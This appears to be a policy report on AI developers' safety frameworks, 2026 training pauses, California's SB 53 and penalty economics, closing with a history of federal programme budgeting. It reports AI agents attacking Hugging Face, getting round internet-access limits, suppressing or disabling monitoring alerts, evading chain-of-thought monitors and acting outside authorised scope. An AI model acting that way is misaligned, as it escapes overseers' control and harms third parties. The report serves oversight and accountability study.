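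Version 3.4 also specified that this part of the threshold doesn't apply if AI speeds up research but something else slows it down enough that overall progress doesn't accelerate. For example, suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to threefold, but help from AI systems restored it to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but the overall rate would not have increased. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might well continue at the same pace. A separate trigger applies if models could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost.

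Anthropic also uses this definition beyond research policy, to decide which models are "highly capable". That classification determines when its duties to delay apply and when a heavily redacted Risk Report must have an outside reviewer, so narrowing the definition can postpone several obligations at once.

Version 3.4 could weaken internal scrutiny because it requires Anthropic to share the fully unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. This change may be necessary, since the company had grown and some of the material was very sensitive. Under the same version, Anthropic must also disclose when it redacts the public report. Version 3.4, like version 2.2, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer joint responsibility for the "ultimate determination" on releases.

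### Telling learning from weakening

A change log is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic keeps every version of its policy online, marks the changes in most of them, and commits to publishing each update on or before the day it takes effect. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change to the framework it covers. But Anthropic addresses SB 53 through a separate compliance framework, so the log for its better-known policy is mostly voluntary. Stelling and colleagues had to identify the changes to xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks themselves.

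A company's reasons for revising a framework need more care, because it can nearly always produce one. In its version log, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had once completed evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests. That could well be true, but Anthropic could also have kept the deadline and started earlier. If a company relaxes each rule it misses, its compliance record will look excellent even though its rules require very little. Anthropic's explanation is useful mainly because it implies that tests under the six-month rule should be noticeably more thorough, and outsiders can look for that in later system cards.

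Changing a framework close to a release can raise suspicion, but the timing rarely shows why the company made the change. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stronger security standard had to stop, and it activated the standard the same month. A company that couldn't meet the standard in time would have made the same change. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model didn't affect the risk much. That argument is specific enough for a security expert to dispute, unlike the explanations given for most framework changes.

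A similar question arises about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. However, it had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covered much of the same material as the analysis the old threshold would have required.

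The best public record of changes is for the roadmap goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of goals it has completed or altered. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It had "moderate confidence" of meeting the target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic dates the goal's completion to 6 October 2026 and reported it on 19 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. Readers can compare the original goal and stated confidence with the claimed completion, but Anthropic assessed its own work, and an early finish could mean that the goal was easy.

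### OpenAI promises a rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra, a new model close to "Critical", the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely written in 2023.

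This reason is plausible, because the thresholds were old and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a model could do serious damage during testing, before release. But the timing is awkward, because a company has the strongest motive to move its top threshold just as its models reach it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified Astra as Critical under the company's existing framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since a lower classification would have required less of the company.

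The new text is worth comparing with the existing framework, as Stelling and colleagues did for xAI and Google DeepMind. The existing framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development and before release, and sets conditions on any adjustment made in response to competitors. If the rewrite drops either requirement, new monitoring elsewhere wouldn't necessarily make up for it. In November, OpenAI published an outline of its safeguards from research to deployment, including sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring. The outline is useful as an account of current practice, but OpenAI could change that practice without breaking a promise.

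### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed more work than in any earlier episode in this report. Most of the August details come from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* and OpenAI's own posts. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) covers a broader halt in September, and *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) covers the withheld release. Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and its chief executive described its later pauses in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

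| Developer and month | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of stronger security controls | From 7 August, until each piece of work met the controls | Tests suggesting a Critical cyber capability, for which the framework requires safeguards during development | OpenAI began a limited release on 3 September |
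| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Security overhaul after the Hugging Face attack, along with concern about Astra | Training restarted |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same overhaul | The run went ahead |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Open-ended | An agent in training got round a limit on internet access | OpenAI made a restart conditional on further safeguards |
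| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No new release date |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests | No date given for the evaluations |
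| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's own decision; it denied that an incident was the cause | Review due in January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Anthropic's own decision | No date given |

Only the restriction on Astra has a clear basis in a written framework. OpenAI's tests pointed to a threshold that required safeguards during development, and OpenAI stopped work that lacked them. This is how an if-then commitment should work. But the restriction can't be attributed entirely to the framework, because the Hugging Face attack had happened a few weeks earlier and OpenAI might have tightened its controls anyway.

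Incidents or test results prompted OpenAI's other pauses, and the company hasn't tied those pauses to a particular clause of its framework. The framework can still help, since staff who already run tests and report to a safety committee will probably notice a problem sooner and find it easier to stop. But OpenAI seems to have concluded that its existing controls were too weak more because of the attack than because of the framework.

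OpenAI let work restart only once training runs met its new requirements, which was better than imposing a fixed delay. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that for as long as runs fell short, "that's how long people are unable to proceed". A fixed two-week pause ends after two weeks even if nothing has improved. A condition gives staff who want their computing power back a reason to fix the problem, though it also gives them a reason to argue that they've fixed it.

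### What the pauses cost, and who can end them

In February, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, but it still delayed in November. The company denied that an incident had forced the delay, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quoted Amodei as saying that it acted "proactively". Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't obviously require the delay either, since Anthropic hadn't claimed to be in either of the situations that trigger a duty to delay.

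Anthropic announced the delay at a bad time commercially, eleven days after it listed on the stock market on 19 November. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the delays as costly, and new shareholders would have preferred an earlier product. On its face, the decision meets the hardest test of adoption, which is whether safety work continues when it is expensive.

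It is harder to tell how much the decision set Anthropic back, because outsiders don't know when the training run would otherwise have started. Anthropic used the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that protect model weights better. If setting up those systems would have delayed the run anyway, the decision set Anthropic back less than it appears. Looking at the longer record, thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force the choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

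Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, each would be unavailable for that research for about 15% of the time before the next one. Research would slow by less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The rule is modest, but unlike the one-off pauses, it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not there has been an incident.

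A practice that a chief executive announced in an essay would be more durable inside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the board has to approve changes to that policy and Anthropic has to log them. If the practice appears only in the essay, he can abandon it much more easily, and his successor could do so more easily still. Anthropic is considering a broader approach to the speed of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap promised a policy framework on the subject by January 15, 2027.

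All these pauses happened within about four months, under leaders who had publicly committed themselves to safety and while the Hugging Face attack was still recent. They are decent evidence that both companies will accept delays under those conditions, but weak evidence of what a new chief executive would do two years after the last serious incident, with investors asking why a competitor is ahead. Anthropic's January review will be a somewhat harder test than the original decision. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* quotes Amodei's promise to extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. If Anthropic does so after a rival has released a stronger model, the extension will be better evidence of durability than the first six weeks of delay.

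## Who checks compliance and what a breach costs

A developer that breaks its own framework is penalized only if evidence reaches someone outside the company, that person notices that it conflicts with the framework, an authority investigates, and a court or regulator acts. Most of the people involved see only part of the record.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Collect reports and publish anonymised summaries; it can't fine anyone |
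| California's Attorney General | Whistleblowers' reports and documents obtained by subpoena | Sue for penalties under SB 53, or for orders and penalties under older laws |
| EU AI Office | Frameworks, model reports and, on request, other documents and the model itself | Demand corrections, restrict or withdraw a model, fine the company |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents it demands in an investigation | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices |
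| Auditors under Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Company records opened for the audit | Report on compliance; they can't fine anyone |
| Watchdog groups and journalists | Published documents and leaks | Publicise a breach or complain to an authority |

### How evidence leaves the company

Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the office must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of these incidents by January 2027.

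The definition of an incident is narrow. Steptoe, a law firm, lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

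According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an amendment narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the July attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI safety incident of the year. The attack is hard to fit into this list. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, but no death or injury has come to light. That leaves the fourth kind of incident, and OpenAI could argue that the attack did not increase the risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

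A later discovery might fit better. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

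OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information, which closely describes the Hugging Face attack.

Employees can supply information that the official reports leave out. SB 53 protects certain staff from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe they know of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for a court order and legal fees, and once she makes an initial case, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. Steptoe notes that nobody else can sue privately under the law. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly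 reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures.

The engineer who knew that a colleague had left Heron's worst test results out of a report could probably use these protections. A contractor who ran the same tests might not be covered, because the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions. This gap matters because developers often bring in outsiders for red-teaming.

### Auditors and verifiers

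An auditor can check compliance without waiting for an incident or a whistleblower. If Heron's framework required 200 hours of expert attacks on its filters, an auditor could compare the test logs with the release date, while a journalist would have to rely on the company's word. Illinois will require such audits every year from 2028, and the requirement may spread. According to Khan, the federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026 proposed codifying several state laws, including SB 315.

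The developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Two California bills from 2025 tried to address this problem. AB 1405, as introduced, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some legal protection if their models injured someone.

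A register would make it easier to remove a dishonest auditor, but the developer would still be paying the auditor. The SB 813 approach gives companies a much stronger reason to seek verification, because a certificate can save them money in court. It also gives them a stronger reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and a lenient certificate would weaken victims' cases. The state would therefore need to watch the certifiers closely.

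### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

Until regular audits begin, outsiders reading documents make most of the public comparisons between what AI developers promise and what they do. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI treated its new coding model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but couldn't rule it out.

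*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that a High rating in cybersecurity also triggered safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card.

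Other readers disagreed about how ambiguous the clause was. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it was clear and that OpenAI hadn't followed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the safeguards "probably" applied to large-scale internal deployment. That supports the Midas Project's reading, though the "probably" suggests the wording was somewhat ambiguous, which favors OpenAI.

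OpenAI's weakest point is that it was cautious about only one half of its own test. It assumed High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but for autonomy it relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement, while acknowledging that it had no definitive way to measure it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it might well have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading. It could also have published the clarification before the release, since SB 53 lets developers amend their frameworks at any time.

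Only California's Attorney General could have taken the matter to court. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

By the time of the next dispute, OpenAI had a second framework. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework for SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as well.

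The newer document covers four categories of risk and sorts models into tiers. A model in the top tier for cyber offence, for example, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assigned no tiers and had no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra against the Preparedness Framework. The company said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements.

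How much a reader loses without the tiers depends on the category.

| Category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Nearest result under the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Cybersecurity level; Astra was "Critical" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biological and chemical level |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined yet | None |
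| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Self-improvement level, which covers only part of the risk |

For biological and chemical weapons, the second tier uses almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, so a reader can convert one into the other. For cyber offence, Astra's Critical rating points fairly clearly to the top tier. OpenAI hasn't defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, so it couldn't have published one. The serious gap is loss of control, the danger behind most of OpenAI's trouble in 2026.

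GPT-6 Astra shows what a tier would have added. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that models of this class could evade monitoring of their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which staff told the models to evade the monitor. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.

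A model is in the second tier for loss of control if it performs about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including this one. OpenAI published the evidence on Astra's evasion but not its conclusion about whether the evasion was reliable enough to count, which the tier would have shown.

### Did OpenAI promise to publish them?

Under its framework, OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is looser than the commitment Forlini describes, which is to assign each new model a tier in every category. OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and it documents the results of its risk assessments in what SB 53 calls transparency reports. It does not expressly promise in the framework to publish a tier for every model.

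The Midas Project can still make a decent argument by combining these passages. If OpenAI reviewed Astra's tier for loss of control before accepting the risk, the tier was presumably one of the results that SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise. OpenAI can answer that tiers are an internal aid and that its system cards contain the substance in another form. That answer is good for cyber offence but much weaker for loss of control, where no other rating serves the same purpose.

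Forlini also writes that the tiers carry different safeguards. In the framework, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations and doesn't list them by tier, so publishing a tier would have given readers more information without obliging OpenAI to do anything in particular.

A court would have to settle several points that SB 53 leaves open.

It is unclear which of OpenAI's two frameworks is binding. The *Frontier Governance Framework* presents itself as the legal document, but it also says that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides. Some of the clearest promises are in the *Preparedness Framework*, including the promise to have safeguards in place while a Critical model is still under development. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and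 covers internal use only "in some cases". If only the newer document is enforceable, much of the testing that precedes a release could fall outside it.

A self-written framework with penalties attached is partly like a contract and partly like a penal law, so ambiguity in OpenAI's framework could count for or against the company. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but they tend to read an unclear penal law in favour of the accused.

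SB 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading claims. The clause that penalises developers for failing to comply with their own frameworks contains no such exemption, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

The maximum penalty depends on how many violations a judge finds. It would be $1 million for one continuing omission, $3 million for three incomplete reports, or $9 million for nine missing tiers, one for each of three models in each of the three categories that have defined tiers.

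### What California did instead

No penalty case under SB 53 appears to have reached a court by the end of November 2026. California has sued OpenAI, but the state's two claims are based on older laws.

The case grew out of the Hugging Face attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month, as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He also said his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Other states questioned OpenAI too, and Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 that demanded an explanation.

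Bonta sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. His first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In his second, he asks the court to treat OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public about its safeguards while failing "to comply with its own internal policies", an allegation close to the main subject of SB 53. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

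The older laws suit the facts better in some ways. Under them, California can rely on what OpenAI told the public outside its framework, and doesn't have to show that the company broke a particular sentence of the framework. It can also challenge dangerous testing directly, whether or not the framework covers models before release.

The investigation also showed the limits of a subpoena against a reluctant company. California complains that it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

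On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same law, citing incidents in which AI agents had acted without human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, so the case could fail before a judge considers the companies' safety practices.

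### Regulators in Brussels and Washington

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had more direct powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn.

The office has an advantage in a dispute like the one over Astra's tiers. OpenAI's public document is only a summary of its European framework, but officials can ask for the full version and the model report behind it. Within a week, they may be able to find out things that the Midas Project has no way to learn. They can also consider whether OpenAI's method is good enough, while a Californian court would mainly consider whether OpenAI did what it had written.

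In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that deceives the public about its safety practices. It usually can't seek a civil penalty for a first deception, so it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks penalties if the company violates it. This process is slow, but an order of that length would outlast the tenure of most chief executives and most versions of a safety framework.

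### What a breach costs

Economists usually model deterrence with a simple product:

expected penalty = chance of detection and sanction × fine

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The company is penalized only if evidence gets out, someone matches it to the framework, an authority brings a case, and the authority wins. If each step has a one-in-two chance once the previous ones have happened, the overall chance is 1 in 16, or 6.25%.

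Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the maximum is $1 million per violation. At those odds, the expected penalty is $62,500.

A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Suppose Heron's developer is that size and would lose $8 million in profit by delaying the launch to finish a promised test. The last column of the table shows how likely a sanction would have to be for the expected penalty to equal that $8 million.

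| Maximum fine | Time to earn it | Expected penalty at 6.25% | Chance needed to offset $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 13 minutes | $62,500 | Not possible |
| SB 53, nine violations: $9 million | 2 hours | $562,500 | 89% |
| Earlier version of SB 53: $10 million | 2.2 hours | $625,000 | 80% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover: $1.2 billion | 11 days | $75 million | 0.7% |

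Better detection alone can't make the California fine deter a single violation. Heron's developer would come out $7 million ahead even if it were certain to pay the fine. The legislature's decision to cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million therefore mattered, although $10 million would also have been small for a company of this size.

A fine at the European maximum of 3% of revenue would deter this breach even if the chance of a sanction were only 1 in 100, but a regulator is unlikely to impose anything close to that for one unfinished test. California's maximum is fixed at $1 million regardless of revenue, so it falls hardest on the smallest firms with the full duties. Even a developer with revenue of just over $500 million takes in that much in about 17 hours.

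How a court counts violations could also matter far more than whether the penalty for each is $2,500 or $1 million. In its suit against OpenAI, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted only the 80 reported losses of control, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. If it instead counted a million customers who had each received a misleading assurance, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

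### Orders, lawsuits and reputation

A court order can cost more than the fine that accompanies it. If a company has $40 billion in annual revenue and a tenth of it comes from one product, keeping that product off the market for a month costs about $333 million in sales. The EU could keep a model off the market directly by withdrawing it. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The cost of both would depend on the details of the judgment.

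Litigation also exposes private records. Once a case reaches the stage where each side must disclose documents, the plaintiffs may see minutes, test results and warnings from staff, which other people can then use. OpenAI was already facing suits from at least eight states over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, and evidence that it had ignored its own safety rules in one setting could hurt it in another. A company might follow its framework mainly to avoid having to defend a breach in court.

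Reputational pressure seems to work better against visible harm than against missing paperwork. After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended its reading and kept the model on sale. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused training, strengthened its controls and asked for a tougher law. The attack was far more serious, and it may have frightened OpenAI's staff for reasons unrelated to publicity. But the contrast suggests that embarrassment won't do much to enforce a framework's procedural promises, because few customers will ever hear about a missing tier.

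### Strict enforcement and weaker promises

SB 53 already gives developers an incentive to make vague promises, and heavier fines would strengthen it. At the same 6.25% chance of a sanction, a maximum fine two hundred times larger would raise the expected penalty for one violation to $12.5 million, more than the $8 million that Heron's developer gains by skipping its test. The developer would then have a good reason to finish the test, but an equally good reason to remove it from the next version of the framework.

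OpenAI's two frameworks are some evidence that this is happening. The company already had a framework with a fairly clear promise about Critical models in development. It then designated another document for legal purposes, and that document uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its better-known policy.

The companies' choices could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI writes that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond current law and use different definitions, and a company that answers to both California and the EU has good reason to put the required material in one place. With only two companies, we can't tell whether the motive is caution about lawsuits or convenience. Either way, the promises outsiders know best may not be the ones California can enforce.

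Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The median framework scored 18% in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, so even perfect enforcement would have required little of many companies.

California could weaken companies' incentive to promise less without passing a new law. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so the Attorney General could seek a very small penalty when a company promptly reports its own breach and the maximum when it hides one. If Heron's developer had promised 200 hours of testing, stopped at 150 and disclosed the shortfall on the day of release, a penalty of a few thousand dollars would be enough to record the breach, and the company would have less reason to remove the number of hours from its promise.

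## Why programme budgeting lapsed in US civilian agencies

SB 53 has been in force for about a year, and the main duties in New York and Illinois haven't begun, so it is too early to tell whether these mandates will survive a change of leaders or several years without an incident. The record of the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) in US civilian agencies is complete. President Lyndon Johnson ordered it in 1965, departments set it up, and the next administration cancelled the requirement in 1971. The Defense Department had adopted the same system earlier and kept it, which allows a rough comparison.

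PPBS was meant to improve how agencies spent money, so it provides little evidence about how to control a dangerous technology. But much like a safety framework, it required staff to state an objective, compare ways of reaching it and write down their reasons before someone senior decided.

### From the Pentagon to the rest of the government

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, inherited a department in which each armed service prepared its own budget, mostly one year at a time. The Air Force's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines both existed largely to deter a nuclear attack, but nobody had to compare them. McNamara's staff grouped weapons by mission, whichever service owned them, and projected their costs over several years. He could then ask whether the next billion dollars would deter an attack better if spent on bombers or submarines.

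Johnson wanted the same for schools, hospitals and roads. On 25 August 1965 he told his Cabinet that the new system would help them set national goals, choose the most urgent, find the cheapest way of reaching them, see costs beyond the next year, and measure results. Each agency head would need a central planning staff "accountable directly to you" (*Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, 1965). In a memo circulated the same day, he asked them to give the work their personal attention (White House, 1965).

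The budget director, Charles Schultze, issued the instructions on 12 October. They applied in full to 22 agencies, and he encouraged 17 others to follow them. He criticised agencies for crowding their reviews into a few weeks, describing their objectives vaguely, showing their leaders too few alternatives and often not working out what a decision would cost in later years. He also thought formal planning had too little effect on budgets.

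In a covering letter to the head of the CIA, *Letter to Honorable W. F. Raborn, Jr. from Charles L. Schultze* (1965), Schultze warned that PPBS would "never reach its potential" if agencies treated it as a routine change in their budget paperwork.

According to Held's *PPBS comes to Washington* (1966), all departments and most agencies first used the system in May 1966, in rough spending plans for the fiscal year starting 14 months later. They had only about seven months after receiving the instructions to recruit analysts, reclassify all their work and plan several years of spending.

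### How the system worked

A hypothetical road-safety agency illustrates what the parts of programme budgeting were for. It has three bureaus, which build roads, inspect vehicles and train drivers. Its old budget lists what each bureau spends on salaries, equipment and construction. This shows what the agency buys, but not how much it spends on preventing deaths.

The first step was a programme structure, which sorted all of an agency's work by purpose. Schultze's example was a category for improving higher education, with engineering and science as a subcategory. The level below listed specific products, such as the number of teachers to be trained in new mathematics. Categories could cut across bureaus, and Schultze encouraged this because it put close substitutes side by side. The road-safety agency would have a "reducing road deaths" category that included some work from all three bureaus.

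Analysts then compared alternatives. For example, the road-safety agency might have to choose between installing crash barriers and running courses for new drivers. The Budget Bureau, the President's budget office, sent each agency questions, which the agency answered in issue papers.

| | Crash barriers | Driver courses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in year 1 | $10 million | $2 million |
| Cost in each of years 2 to 5 | $0.5 million | $2 million |
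| Cost over five years | $12 million | $10 million |
| Deaths prevented over five years | 80 | 50 |
| Cost per death prevented | $150,000 | $200,000 |

The barriers are the better buy over five years, but in a one-year budget they look five times as expensive, and they prevent no deaths in the first year because workers are still installing them.

That conclusion depends on the estimate of 80 deaths. If the barriers prevented fewer than 60, the courses would cost less per death prevented. Schultze also required analysts to identify such uncertainties and show how far the recommendation depended on the main ones. Every year they had to write a programme memorandum for each category, setting out the alternatives and the reasons for the agency head's choices.

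Agencies put their choices into a multi-year plan, usually covering five years, although Schultze allowed longer for slow work such as growing timber. The plan showed costs together with physical results, such as miles of barrier and deaths prevented. Each year staff updated the plan and extended it by a year. To prevent casual changes, Schultze required them to follow a procedure approved by the agency head.

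Finally, staff translated the first year of the plan into the accounts Congress used to vote money. The $10 million for barriers would go into the road bureau's construction account, alongside money for bridges. If Congress then cut that account by a tenth, someone had to work out how many miles of barrier the agency had lost and whether driver courses now made more sense. PPBS depended on this translation working in both directions every year, because otherwise the plan and the budget would diverge.

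Someone also had to check that agencies followed the instructions. In his letter, Schultze stressed that agencies had to finish the first steps by set dates, beginning with naming the official responsible for the system. Suppose the road-safety agency later missed a deadline for a progress report and nobody asked for it. The agency head would learn that the other instructions probably wouldn't be enforced either, and he could safely move his limited number of good staff to work that somebody was going to check.

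The same could happen with the confidential summaries of internal risk that developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services. If a developer sends nothing and no official asks why, the developer will probably draw the same conclusion, and outsiders won't know.

### Why PPBS didn't take hold

In June 1971, the Office of Management and Budget, which had replaced the Budget Bureau, told agencies that they no longer had to submit the multi-year plans, programme memoranda and special studies, or reconcile their programmes with the appropriation accounts. Allen Schick's *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) dates the system's end to this notice, which came less than six years after the requirement began.

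One explanation is a shortage of analysts. Schultze had asked for permanent specialised staffs. An agency with ten categories needed ten programme memoranda a year. If each took two analysts three months, the memoranda would have occupied five analysts full-time, not counting special studies. Twenty-two agencies of that size would have needed 110 analysts, as well as data for them to analyse. Schick agreed that good analysts and good data were scarce.

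The shortage of analysts explains the poor start better than the cancellation. Agencies could train people, so a shortage in 1966 should have eased by 1971. Havens (1977), in *Looking Back at PPBS*, thought the reformers had also wasted knowledge they already had by leaving out the agencies' budget officers. Some of the new analysts thought these officers should "stick to counting beans", but the officers had spent years learning which programmes could absorb more money and which congressmen would object.

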